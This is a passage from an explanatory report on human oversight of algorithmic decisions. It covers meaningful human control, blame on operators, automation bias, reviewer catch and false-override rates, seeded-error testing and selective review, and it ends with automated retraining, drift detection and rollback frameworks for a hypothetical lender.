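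However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. If the relevant reasons were Cigna's reasons for cutting costs, PXDX tracked them well. It failed to track the relevant reasons only if they include the patient's medical need. Laws in many states suggest that medical need is relevant, because they require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The theory shows that the two sides disagree about whose reasons are relevant, but it doesn't settle that question.

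Tracing leads to people other than the doctors who signed. Muney could explain exactly how PXDX worked, and a former official who helped conceive it said Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. These people were much better placed than the doctors to foresee what PXDX would do to patients.

In Allegheny County, a screener who uses the score can track the allegation, which the score alone can't do. Tracing is less certain, because a screener might read a high score as "this child is in danger now" and so accept responsibility for the decision while misunderstanding the tool. If the developers understand the score but regard the decision as the screener's, the county has the same gap as the army in the example. The county could close the gap by teaching screeners what the score predicts.

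### Blame without control

When nobody has closed that gap, someone may still be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame fell on the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant after the 1979 accident. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the relevant water level, so the operators relied on another reading, which misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had known for weeks about the blockages that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

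Elish compares the operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. They had limited control over the system, but they took the blame and so protected its reputation.

A call screener could easily end up in the same position as the bail judges. If a child dies after the screener overrides a high score, investigators and journalists can find that score in the file. If the screener follows a high score and the county investigates an innocent family, few people outside the family will hear of it. The screener therefore has a reason to follow the tool, whatever the caller says.

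Cigna's doctors fit the description less well. The company gave them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared, and the system didn't show them patients' records. But they were licensed physicians who signed statements that care was not medically necessary, knowing they hadn't read the files. Most of the public criticism went to the company. The concept better fits a clinician under SB 1120 or WISeR whose employer requires a signature but doesn't allow enough time to read the file.

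### Is there a right to a human decision?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) begins with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one official looked into it. Huq thinks her story is a misleading argument for giving everyone such a right, because it leaves out the errors that human reviewers add.

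Huq's main example is the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, which the US Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply and in some districts almost doubled. Huq also expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals, so human review may correct errors mainly for people who already have advantages. Huq does not think a human decision is always more dignified, because someone claiming welfare may find it more humiliating to be judged by a hurried stranger than by a machine.

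Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that uses sound data and respects privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

The evidence from Cigna supports Huq's argument about appeals. The patient who won was a physician who pursued the appeal for months, and the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Correcting the list would have helped far more patients than appeals did. Huq was writing about governments, though, so the argument applies to a private insurer only by analogy.

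Huq also makes an exception for ethical or morally charged judgments, which machines should not make. This exception applies to much of what this section discusses. In Allegheny County, estimating the chance of a foster placement is a prediction, and Huq would let a machine make it if the data were good enough. How high that chance must be before officials may enter a family's home is a moral question, so by Huq's account people should decide it.

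Others share some of these doubts but propose different remedies. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right in Article 22 has failed on all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency in ways that go beyond putting a person in the loop. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. Such a right would have given Taylor a way to be heard without requiring an official to reconsider every application, but it would do less for people who never complain.

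### The objection that people judge badly

Human judgment has a poor record in fields other than sentencing, too. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana, et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decisions, while creative tasks showed gains. The paper's title refers to advertising a human in the loop who has no evident effect on the outcome, and the term fairly describes a 1.2-second review.

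The survey's results apply mainly to the factual part of an ethical decision, because researchers can't score a combination as worse without a measure of success. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply to the broader claim that human judgment is so flawed that machines will improve on it. They argue that this claim overlooks how complex human and machine decisions are, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

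That reply doesn't excuse two screeners who treat the same family differently. An office can reduce the inconsistency by having screeners discuss difficult cases and explain their reasons to each other. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on such relationships, both among the professionals who use a system and between those professionals, its developers and the people it affects. Banks worries that confident AI outputs will discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice.

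Software can apply a moral judgment consistently, but a person has to make that judgment first. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test. In a presentation, the company estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and acknowledged that some patients might pay more themselves. Cigna added the test. After that, PXDX could treat all claims with the same codes alike, and a doctor reading one file could at most have made an exception. Reviewing the ethical decision would have required examining that presentation and hearing from patients and their doctors before the list changed.

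## Why does review turn into routine approval, and which remedies work?

Routine approval, or rubber-stamping, is review in which the person accepts outputs without forming a judgment that could change them. A company that has doctors sign refusals in batches can expect mostly routine approval, but it also develops among reviewers who open every file and want to catch mistakes. The remedy depends on the cause. More training won't help a reviewer who already knows that the model is sometimes wrong but has no time to check its outputs.

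### Why reviewers stop checking

Green explains that automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, for instance by confirming a refusal while payslips that contradict it are open on the screen. A reviewer makes an error of omission by failing to act because the software raised no alert.

People are also poor at telling which outputs to distrust. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate, Green reports. In 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how other people had done in a maths test, and some could adjust an estimate they were given. Their adjustments made the estimates less accurate, according to *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary by the researchers, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, in Oxford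 Law Blogs. The students were also less likely to adjust badly wrong estimates than slightly wrong ones.

Seeing a model's answer affects even reviewers who do look for evidence. *Anchoring* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion. A reviewer who would have put an applicant's risk of default at 7% might see the model's 12% and settle on 11%. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that anchoring on AI advice gets worse when people have little time.

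More time doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from a language model and let them check the claims online. After checking, they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. A loan reviewer with 42 minutes could likewise spend them looking for support for a mistaken refusal.

Errors are also easy to miss because they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.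 The students had no AI advice, so trust in a machine can't explain the result. At the lender, wrong outputs are even rarer, at 5%.

Asking several people to vote would not solve this. If each of three reviewers independently has a 49% chance of spotting an error, the majority will spot it about 48% of the time.

A heavy workload makes all of this worse. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to check how an AI system had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating.

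Even a little extra work can make reviewers less likely to reject an output. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check figures on company emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from reports. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but their overall accuracy didn't fall.

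Incentives can push a lender's reviewers to agree with the algorithm, as they can push call screeners to follow a high score. An override might need a written reason and a supervisor's signature, while agreement needs one click. If a reviewer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender attributes the loss to the reviewer, but nobody at the lender finds out when a refusal was wrong. A reviewer who never overrides anything would look fast and reliable in the lender's records.

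These pressures don't always lead to routine approval. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available studies of judges do not suggest over-reliance on risk scores, though they want more research on how judges' behaviour changes over time. The bail judges described earlier readily overrode the algorithm, and most of them made their decisions worse by doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A court or lender therefore has to find out whether its own reviewers override too little or in the wrong cases.

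### Bias or bad information?

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which compared physicians who received erroneous advice from a language model with physicians who received error-free advice. The erroneous advice misled physicians even though they had training in AI, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

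Wrong advice can lead to worse decisions even when people don't trust its source too much. For example, a doctor who receives a wrong blood result will make a worse diagnosis. To isolate a bias towards machines, researchers have to compare how people respond to the same wrong advice from a machine and from a human.

Sele and Chugunova came close to doing this. Their participants saw nearly identical estimates from either a statistical model or other people, and were less likely to adjust the model's, which is a bias towards the machine. But they failed to correct the largest errors from either source, and that bias doesn't explain this failure. A warning about automation bias might help a loan reviewer who defers to the score, but it can't help one whose screen shows nothing that would reveal the error.

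### What the surveys of research found

Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies found none that required anyone to test how people and an algorithm performed together before an agency used the algorithm. Twenty of the policies restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

Green found that policies treated three things as signs of meaningful oversight: reviewers' ability to override the system, their understanding of it, and their independence from it. The research Green reviewed gave little support to any of the three as a safeguard. People in most high-stakes settings could already override the system but tended to do so badly, explanations often increased their trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persisted after training. Green also pointed to an older problem with asking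 people to supervise machines. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known attempt to measure how well people and AI perform together, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

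The average hides a pattern that matters for review. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both results with the same design:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |

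Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

Better AI has not removed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes software in which AI agents find and analyse new experiments as they appear. The software's October 2026 results cover 420 papers, all on generative AI. On average, people again did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The results also vary a great deal between experiments, and an average over writing, coding and medical tasks is weak evidence about any particular lender.

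In medicine, the results of pairing people with AI vary widely. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, described by Sánchez, AI-supported reading of mammograms detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two people read each scan in the usual way. It also cut the reading work by 44%. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by those without it, even though the model alone scored 92%.

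### When review does more good than harm

Whether review helps depends on how often the model is wrong and on two reviewer rates. The *catch rate*, h, is the share of the model's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The *false-override rate*, f, is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) measures how well lawyers rely on AI tools by how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, which are equivalent to 1 − f and h.

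If reviewers examine N cases and the model is wrong in a share e of them, they correct N·e·h errors and spoil N·(1 − e)·f decisions that were right. The net gain in correct decisions is:

N[e·h − (1 − e)·f]

Suppose the lender's model gets 500 of 10,000 applications wrong and 9,500 right. If reviewers correct 60% of the wrong outputs and wrongly change only 4% of the correct ones, they fix 300 errors but introduce 380. The lender ends up with 580 wrong decisions, 80 more than without review.

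Review reduces the total number of errors only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. With a 5% error rate, reviewers have to be 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. The lender's reviewers are only 15 times as likely. The table shows what happens if the lender installs a better model, or if it sends its reviewers only 1,000 cases that contain 300 of the errors.

| | Wrong outputs | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Net gain | Ratio h/f needed |
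|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cases, 5% wrong | 500 | 300 | 380 | −80 | 19 |
| All 10,000 cases, 4% wrong | 400 | 240 | 384 | −144 | 24 |
| 1,000 flagged cases, 30% wrong | 300 | 180 | 28 | +152 | 2.3 |

A more accurate model is harder to improve by review, because reviewers have fewer errors to find and more correct decisions they could wrongly overturn. The same five people who lost the lender 80 correct decisions with the old model would lose it 144 with the new one, even if they were just as careful. Reviewing the flagged cases works because the errors are concentrated there.

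The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they often aren't. Suppose most of the errors reviewers fix are wrongful refusals, and most of the errors they introduce are loans to people who later default. Applicants may then gain while the lender loses money, and someone has to decide how to weigh those results. The formula also doesn't measure the value of a hearing, which a defendant is entitled to no matter how well the judge predicts.

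### How to test reviewers

The lender can't use the formula until it has measured h and f. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect. If reviewers change 1% of the model's outputs, or 100 cases, they have corrected at most 100 of the 500 errors, a catch rate of no more than 20%. A very low override rate is therefore good evidence of routine approval.

A high override rate proves much less than a low one. The reviewers in the example change 680 outputs a month, or 6.8%. That rate might reassure a manager who knew that the model was wrong in 5% of cases, even though most of the changes were mistakes. Green criticises official guidance that treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign, because such guidance encourages overrides without improving them.

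Time per case can also expose routine approval. A reviewer can't read a loan file in four seconds, so a log full of four-second approvals shows that the reviewers weren't reading. But longer times are weak evidence of good judgment. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they were right or wrong.

A *blind second review* gives better evidence. The lender sends a sample of files to colleagues who see neither the model's output nor the original reviewer's decision. If the original reviewers agreed with the model on 97% of the sample and the blind reviewers agree with it on 85%, the displayed output is probably influencing the original reviewers, though the gap doesn't show who is right. Someone with time to establish the facts has to settle the disagreements and should also examine some files on which everyone agreed,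 since people and models can make the same mistake.

The most direct test of the catch rate uses *seeded errors*, cases with a known wrong output that the lender places in the queue. Staff could take a settled application that the model scored correctly, change the displayed score, and stop the case before any decision reaches a customer. If reviewers catch 36 of 60 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 240 seeded errors. If five reviewers split the 60 errors evenly, each sees 12, and the margin for each person's catch rate is about 28 points, far too wide to support a reprimand.

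The lender should put at least as much effort into measuring the false-override rate, f. Even if reviewers fixed 72% of the model's errors, the top of the range for h, they would fix 360 errors and spoil 380 correct decisions. If f were 3% instead of 4%, they would spoil only 285, and reviewing everything would do slightly more good than harm. A one-point change in f affects 95 decisions a month, while a one-point change in h affects five. Measuring a rate near 4% to within one point takes about 1,500 cases in which the lender knows the model was right, and these are slow to collect because outcomes take time to become known.

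Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues found that people corrected 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. A lender that seeded obvious typing mistakes would therefore overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing how often a checker misses a system's own errors with how often it misses planted ones. If the lender's reviewers miss 40% of seeded errors and an audit later shows that they missed 60% of the model's real ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the seeded test has overstated their performance.

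Real catch rates can be much lower than the lender's 60%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and co-authors in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for false statements and missing information.

Reviewers who start from the output have trouble catching missing information. Williams points out that a legal draft doesn't show which relevant cases the software missed, so a reviewer can find them only by redoing the research. Similarly, a loan reviewer who reads only a summary screen can't notice an applicant's second job if the summary omits it. A test that seeded such omissions would mainly measure whether reviewers open the bank statements.

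Unfairness is even harder to seed, because people may disagree about whether it is present. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which might count as unfair under a limit set by the tool's provider, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. The paper notes that the reviewer or a supervisor will often have to decide whether the difference reflects real unfairness.

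### Remedies that change how people review

Having reviewers *judge first*, before they see the model's output, is meant to reduce anchoring. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that earlier research found this reduces over-reliance, and Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, also considers it promising. It takes time, because the reviewer has to work through the file instead of checking a conclusion. The lender could hardly do it properly in 4.2 minutes per application, but it could in 42 minutes. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model may also stick to a wrong first judgment, which would raise f.

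A related idea is to show reviewers the case for both answers. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that a language model answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for each possible answer before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. A lender would gain little from catching more wrong outputs if its reviewers also doubted enough correct ones to cancel the benefit.

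A small medical trial provides some of the best recent evidence that changing the display can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. One group also saw a *nudge*, a prompt that steers attention without restricting choice. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

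The lender shouldn't expect the same gain. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, compared with 5% of the lender's outputs, so the physicians had many more errors to find and fewer correct recommendations to override by mistake. The traffic light also gave physicians a second opinion as well as a reminder to think. If the lender's checking models were trained on the same faulty data as its scoring model, they could show green for the cases that needed attention.

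Evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference, but in 2026 they found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased trust in wrong recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone, which could account for the different results. For example, "Refused because monthly income is €2,200" is useful because a reviewer can check the figure against a bank statement. A chart of how 40 factors interacted might make the refusal look scientific without helping the reviewer check it.

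General training has a poor record. Green reports that it can reduce some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and the physicians in the 2025 trial had been taught about AI. Practice with feedback seems more promising. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Of the unlabelled cell images, 20% were cancerous, and participants also saw practice images with the answers. When half of the practice images were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the rare cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. A lender could copy this by giving reviewers feedback on a practice set with many wrong outputs. It would also have to watch f, because people who expect more errors tend to raise more false alarms.

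Other remedies are meant to motivate reviewers. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, though it was only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI did better because they let fewer errors through. But more than half of the suggestions that Beck and colleagues used to score people were wrong, which favoured sceptics. With a model that is right 95% of the time, equally sceptical reviewers could spoil more decisions than they saved, so the result doesn't mean a lender should hire sceptics.

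*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends removing the penalty for disagreement by ensuring that overrides don't harm reviewers' careers and by requiring reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If the lender's reviewers spent 30 seconds explaining each decision, that would take 5,000 of their 42,000 minutes. They could no longer agree with one click, but they could still paste the same sentence into every file, so somebody would have to read a sample of the explanations.

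### Sending only some cases to people

The arithmetic suggests choosing cases for human review more carefully. In *learning to defer*, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. The basic rule is to hand over a case if the model is more likely than the person to get it wrong, after allowing for the person's time.

At the lender, the person checks the model's output instead of starting afresh, so the rule uses the two rates. If p is the chance that the model is wrong about a particular case, review helps when p·h is greater than (1 − p)·f, which means when:

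p > f/(h + f)

With h at 60% and f at 4%, the cut-off is 6.25%. The average application has a 5% chance of a wrong output, which is below the cut-off, so reviewing every application does harm. The flagged cases average 30%, which is above it. If more cases exceed the cut-off than the reviewers have time for, the lender should send the reviewers those with the highest p.

The difficulty is estimating p, which isn't the same as the applicant's chance of default. A model can be confident about an applicant because it has read the wrong income. To learn where its model goes wrong, the lender needs cases that experts have examined closely. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) works out how many such evaluations an organisation needs and uses them to set rules for when to release an AI answer and when to send it to an expert. The rules aim to automate as much as possible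 while keeping errors among the released answers below a limit.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that combine the predictions of people and models using only the probabilities each one states. It proves that a rule guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate of them, in any setting, must essentially always follow the same person or model, though it can switch when another is completely certain. A lender can do better than this only by learning something about its own cases and reviewers, so it can't just copy another lender's rule.

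Experimental evidence for dividing the work between people and AI is encouraging but limited. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) explored letting AI handle part of high-volume content moderation by itself, instead of advising a person on every post. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but this doesn't establish that it caused them.

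Selective review also fails if the flags are poor. If the lender picked its 1,000 cases at random, they would contain about 50 errors, and the reviewers would fix 30 of them but wrongly change 38 correct decisions. Even good flags leave 200 errors among the other 9,000 applications. The errors caused by the Equifax fault would probably have gone unflagged, because the wrong scores looked normal.

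*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the US food-assistance programme to test what happens when software misses errors. When the software flagged 60% of detectable errors, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 25. With perfect detection, the figures were 21 and 27, so ordinary review helped more when the software missed more errors. The lender could likewise review a small random sample of unflagged cases, mainly to find out what its flags miss. Reviewers could report suspected errors in that sample for a closer look instead of overriding the decisions on the spot.

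The law firm Burges Salmon notes that spot checks don't count as sufficient human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance. The 9,000 applicants whose cases nobody reviews must therefore receive the legal safeguards described earlier. The lender can avoid those requirements by properly reviewing all 10,000 cases, but in the example it then makes 232 more wrong decisions a month than it would with selective review.

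The safeguards can partly make up for the missing review. An applicant who objects often has information the model lacks, so objections help find cases with a high p.

A lender that wants to review everyone could also restrict the reasons for overriding the model. Suppose reviewers may override it only when they find a fact that it lacked or had wrong, such as the weekend job in the earlier example. They would catch fewer errors, perhaps 30% of them, but might spoil only 1% of correct decisions. They would then fix 150 errors and spoil 95 correct decisions, a net gain of 55. A seeded test could show whether those rates are realistic. The rule could also be too strict, because a reviewer who noticed an obvious injustice but found no new fact would have to let it stand.

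### Proving that oversight works

Green would make evidence of this kind a condition of using an algorithm, along with the written justification and public approval described earlier. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, might be unacceptable however accurate the software or careful the reviewer. For the rest, Green would weigh how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people alone should decide. In between, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it helps them.

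Green suggests testing whether a form of oversight works, first in quick, cheap laboratory experiments with laypeople and then with the officials who will use it. One of Green's models for public approval is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Monitoring would continue after the launch because officials' use of an algorithm can change over time.

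Laboratory results may not carry over to real work. Participants know they are in an experiment, and they don't face a queue of 10,000 applications or a manager who dislikes overrides. Testing also costs money that a small agency may not have. But without testing, rule-makers can only assume that review works, as they still do. New York's courts, for example, adopted a policy, in effect since June 2026, with a model rule that judges may apply. The rule requires people who file AI-assisted documents to "carefully review" them. Williams finds that nobody has measured how likely such review is to catch errors, and that the duty applies to people without lawyers as well as to professionals.

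The lender isn't a government agency, but it could apply Green's test before hiring anyone by running the seeded cases under each arrangement it was considering and comparing the results. With the rates in the example, it would have to reject a plan to review every application under the current rules, even though that plan would look the most careful.

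## How do automated retraining and rollback work?

A lender's measured catch rate and false-override rate apply to one model. If software replaces that model overnight, the reviewers face different errors, perhaps without knowing it. In the usual cycle, software monitors the model in use for drift, decides whether to retrain, and trains and tests a candidate. It then releases the candidate in stages and either promotes it to full use or rolls back to the earlier model.

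### Detecting drift

Drift can be sudden, as when a new regulation takes effect, or gradual, as when customers' habits change over several years. An old pattern, such as heavier spending before holidays, can also return. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) treat these kinds separately in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* because a detector that suits one may miss another.

Most detectors track the model's error rate. One of the simplest is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), introduced in 2004. Each time the outcome of a decision arrives, the software updates the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s, which is roughly how far chance alone would move an error rate based on n cases:

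s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The software also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and signals drift when it reaches p_min + 3·s_min. At the warning level it starts saving data for a possible update, and at the drift level it replaces the model, according to *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026).

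Suppose the hypothetical lender could learn immediately whether each decision was right. After 10,000 decisions with 5% errors, s is about 0.22 percentage points, so the warning level is 5.44% and the drift level is 5.65%. If the error rate then jumps to 8%, p rises slowly because it still includes the 10,000 earlier decisions. On average, the warning comes after about 800 more decisions and the drift signal after about 1,740, which is five days of applications. If the error rate rises only to 5.5%, the lender makes 50 more wrong decisions a month, but p settles near 5.5% and will probably never trigger the drift signal.

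A real lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repaid, so its alarm would come a year and five days after the change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls it impractical to monitor accuracy when outcomes arrive this late. The software can instead monitor the inputs or the model's predictions, for example by comparing the incomes of this month's applicants with those of last year's. Khan and Sadaoui note that such methods raise more false alarms.

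In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) studied a set of 590,000 transactions used for fraud detection. Of the 428 inputs, 190 had shifted between the first half of the data and the second, yet the model did not consistently get worse. A lender that retrained whenever its inputs changed would often replace a model that still worked.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Dasari also compared three ways to time retraining: at fixed intervals, when the recent error rate passes a limit, and when a detector called ADWIN finds that recent errors differ from earlier ones. Each policy could retrain only a limited number of times, and each new model took time to train and install. On one data set, from the US online lender LendingClub, the model retrained at fixed intervals predicted 70.4% of loan outcomes correctly after the drift, compared with 69.2% with ADWIN, 66.7% with the error limit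 and 48.9% without retraining.

The alarms did worse on simulated data because the error limit used up most of its retrains on random fluctuations before the drift began, and ADWIN often missed gradual drift. The alarms did slightly better than the schedule when old patterns kept returning, though that difference could be due to chance.

The schedule's lead over ADWIN on the loans was small and was measured on only three versions of the data. Dasari also assumed that every outcome arrives immediately, and expects delays to make the alarms perform even worse. A lender on a fixed schedule doesn't have to wait for an alarm, but each new model is still trained mainly on loans made a year or more ago.

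A schedule can also call for retraining too often. In Dasari's simulation, the software could not start a retrain while another was in progress. When each retrain took 520 steps and was scheduled every 500, the software skipped every second one. A lender that plans to retrain monthly but needs five weeks to train and install a model would get a new model only every two months.

When the model instead learned a little from each case, the timing of full retrains made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. Updating the model this way would be hard in lending, where outcomes arrive late. Changing it after every case also makes it harder to identify which version the lender tested and which one it should restore.

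### The states of Retrain-Alert-Rollback

Dasari's policies can only retrain the model or leave it alone. The Retrain-Alert-Rollback framework (RAR), which Sadeghian and colleagues published in November 2026, can also alert a person or undo an update. The software is always in one of five states. The numbers given for these states are the settings from the main tests.

| State | What happens | What ends it |
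|---|---|---|
| Serving | The current model decides every case | All three conditions for retraining hold |
| Canary-1 | The candidate decides 20% of cases | 300 of its cases have known outcomes, or a check fails |
| Canary-2 | The candidate decides every case, and the old model scores them in a shadow run | 600 cases have known outcomes, or a check fails |
| Soft hold | The old model decides after a candidate performed poorly | 1,500 cases pass, or accuracy falls severely |
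| Hard hold | The old model decides after the data looked corrupt | 200 clean cases arrive in a row, or 5,000 cases pass |

The software retrains the model only if a detector has signalled drift, outcomes are available for at least 70% of the cases in the training period, and the current model has lost a set amount of accuracy (5 percentage points in the tests) compared with a period shortly before the drift. This comparison period ends 200 cases before the estimated start of the drift, because detectors react late and the last cases before an alarm may already be affected.

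If there is drift but either of the other conditions is not met, the software alerts a person and keeps the current model. At the lender, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94% would trigger an alert but not retraining, unless the lender chose a lower limit.

During the canary stages, the software rolls back if the candidate is less accurate than the old model by more than a set margin, or if the incoming data look corrupt. It also rolls back if the candidate finishes a stage with lower accuracy than always predicting the most common outcome would give. If outcomes stop arriving, it rolls back after a time limit.

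To be promoted, the candidate must also pass a test that counts only the cases where exactly one of the two models was right:

z = (cases only the candidate got right − cases only the old model got right) / √(sum of the two)

The software promotes the candidate if z is at least 1. Suppose 60 of the 600 cases count and the candidate was right on 35 of them. Then z is 10/√60, or 1.3, and the candidate passes. If it was right on only 33, z would be 0.8 and the software would keep the old model. The threshold is low, since a candidate no better than the old model would pass about 16% of the time.

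This test would mislead a lender, because a lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes. In Canary-2, the candidate model decides which loans to make. If it rejects applicants whom the old model would have accepted, the lender never learns which of them would have repaid. The candidate could therefore reject many of these good borrowers and still pass the test.

RAR has two kinds of hold because a single waiting period can't suit both corrupt data and real drift. A long wait stops the software from repeatedly retraining on corrupt data, but it can also block retraining when real drift follows. The planned test never produced this situation, so Sadeghian and colleagues built another data stream that did. In all 30 runs, a single long wait was still blocking retraining when the drift arrived, whereas the hard hold had already ended because the data were clean again. The version with two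 holds finished 4.5 percentage points more accurate. This test shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

The check for corrupt data looks for signs such as missing values, frozen values and unusual averages. It caught 99.9% of an obvious kind of corruption but only 0.5% of a subtle kind, in which some values changed units and others disappeared. A check like this could easily have missed Equifax's wrong scores.

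### Do the extra steps pay off?

Sadeghian and colleagues judge each policy by its net utility, U:

U = correct predictions − C_r·N_r − C_a·N_a − C_b·N_b

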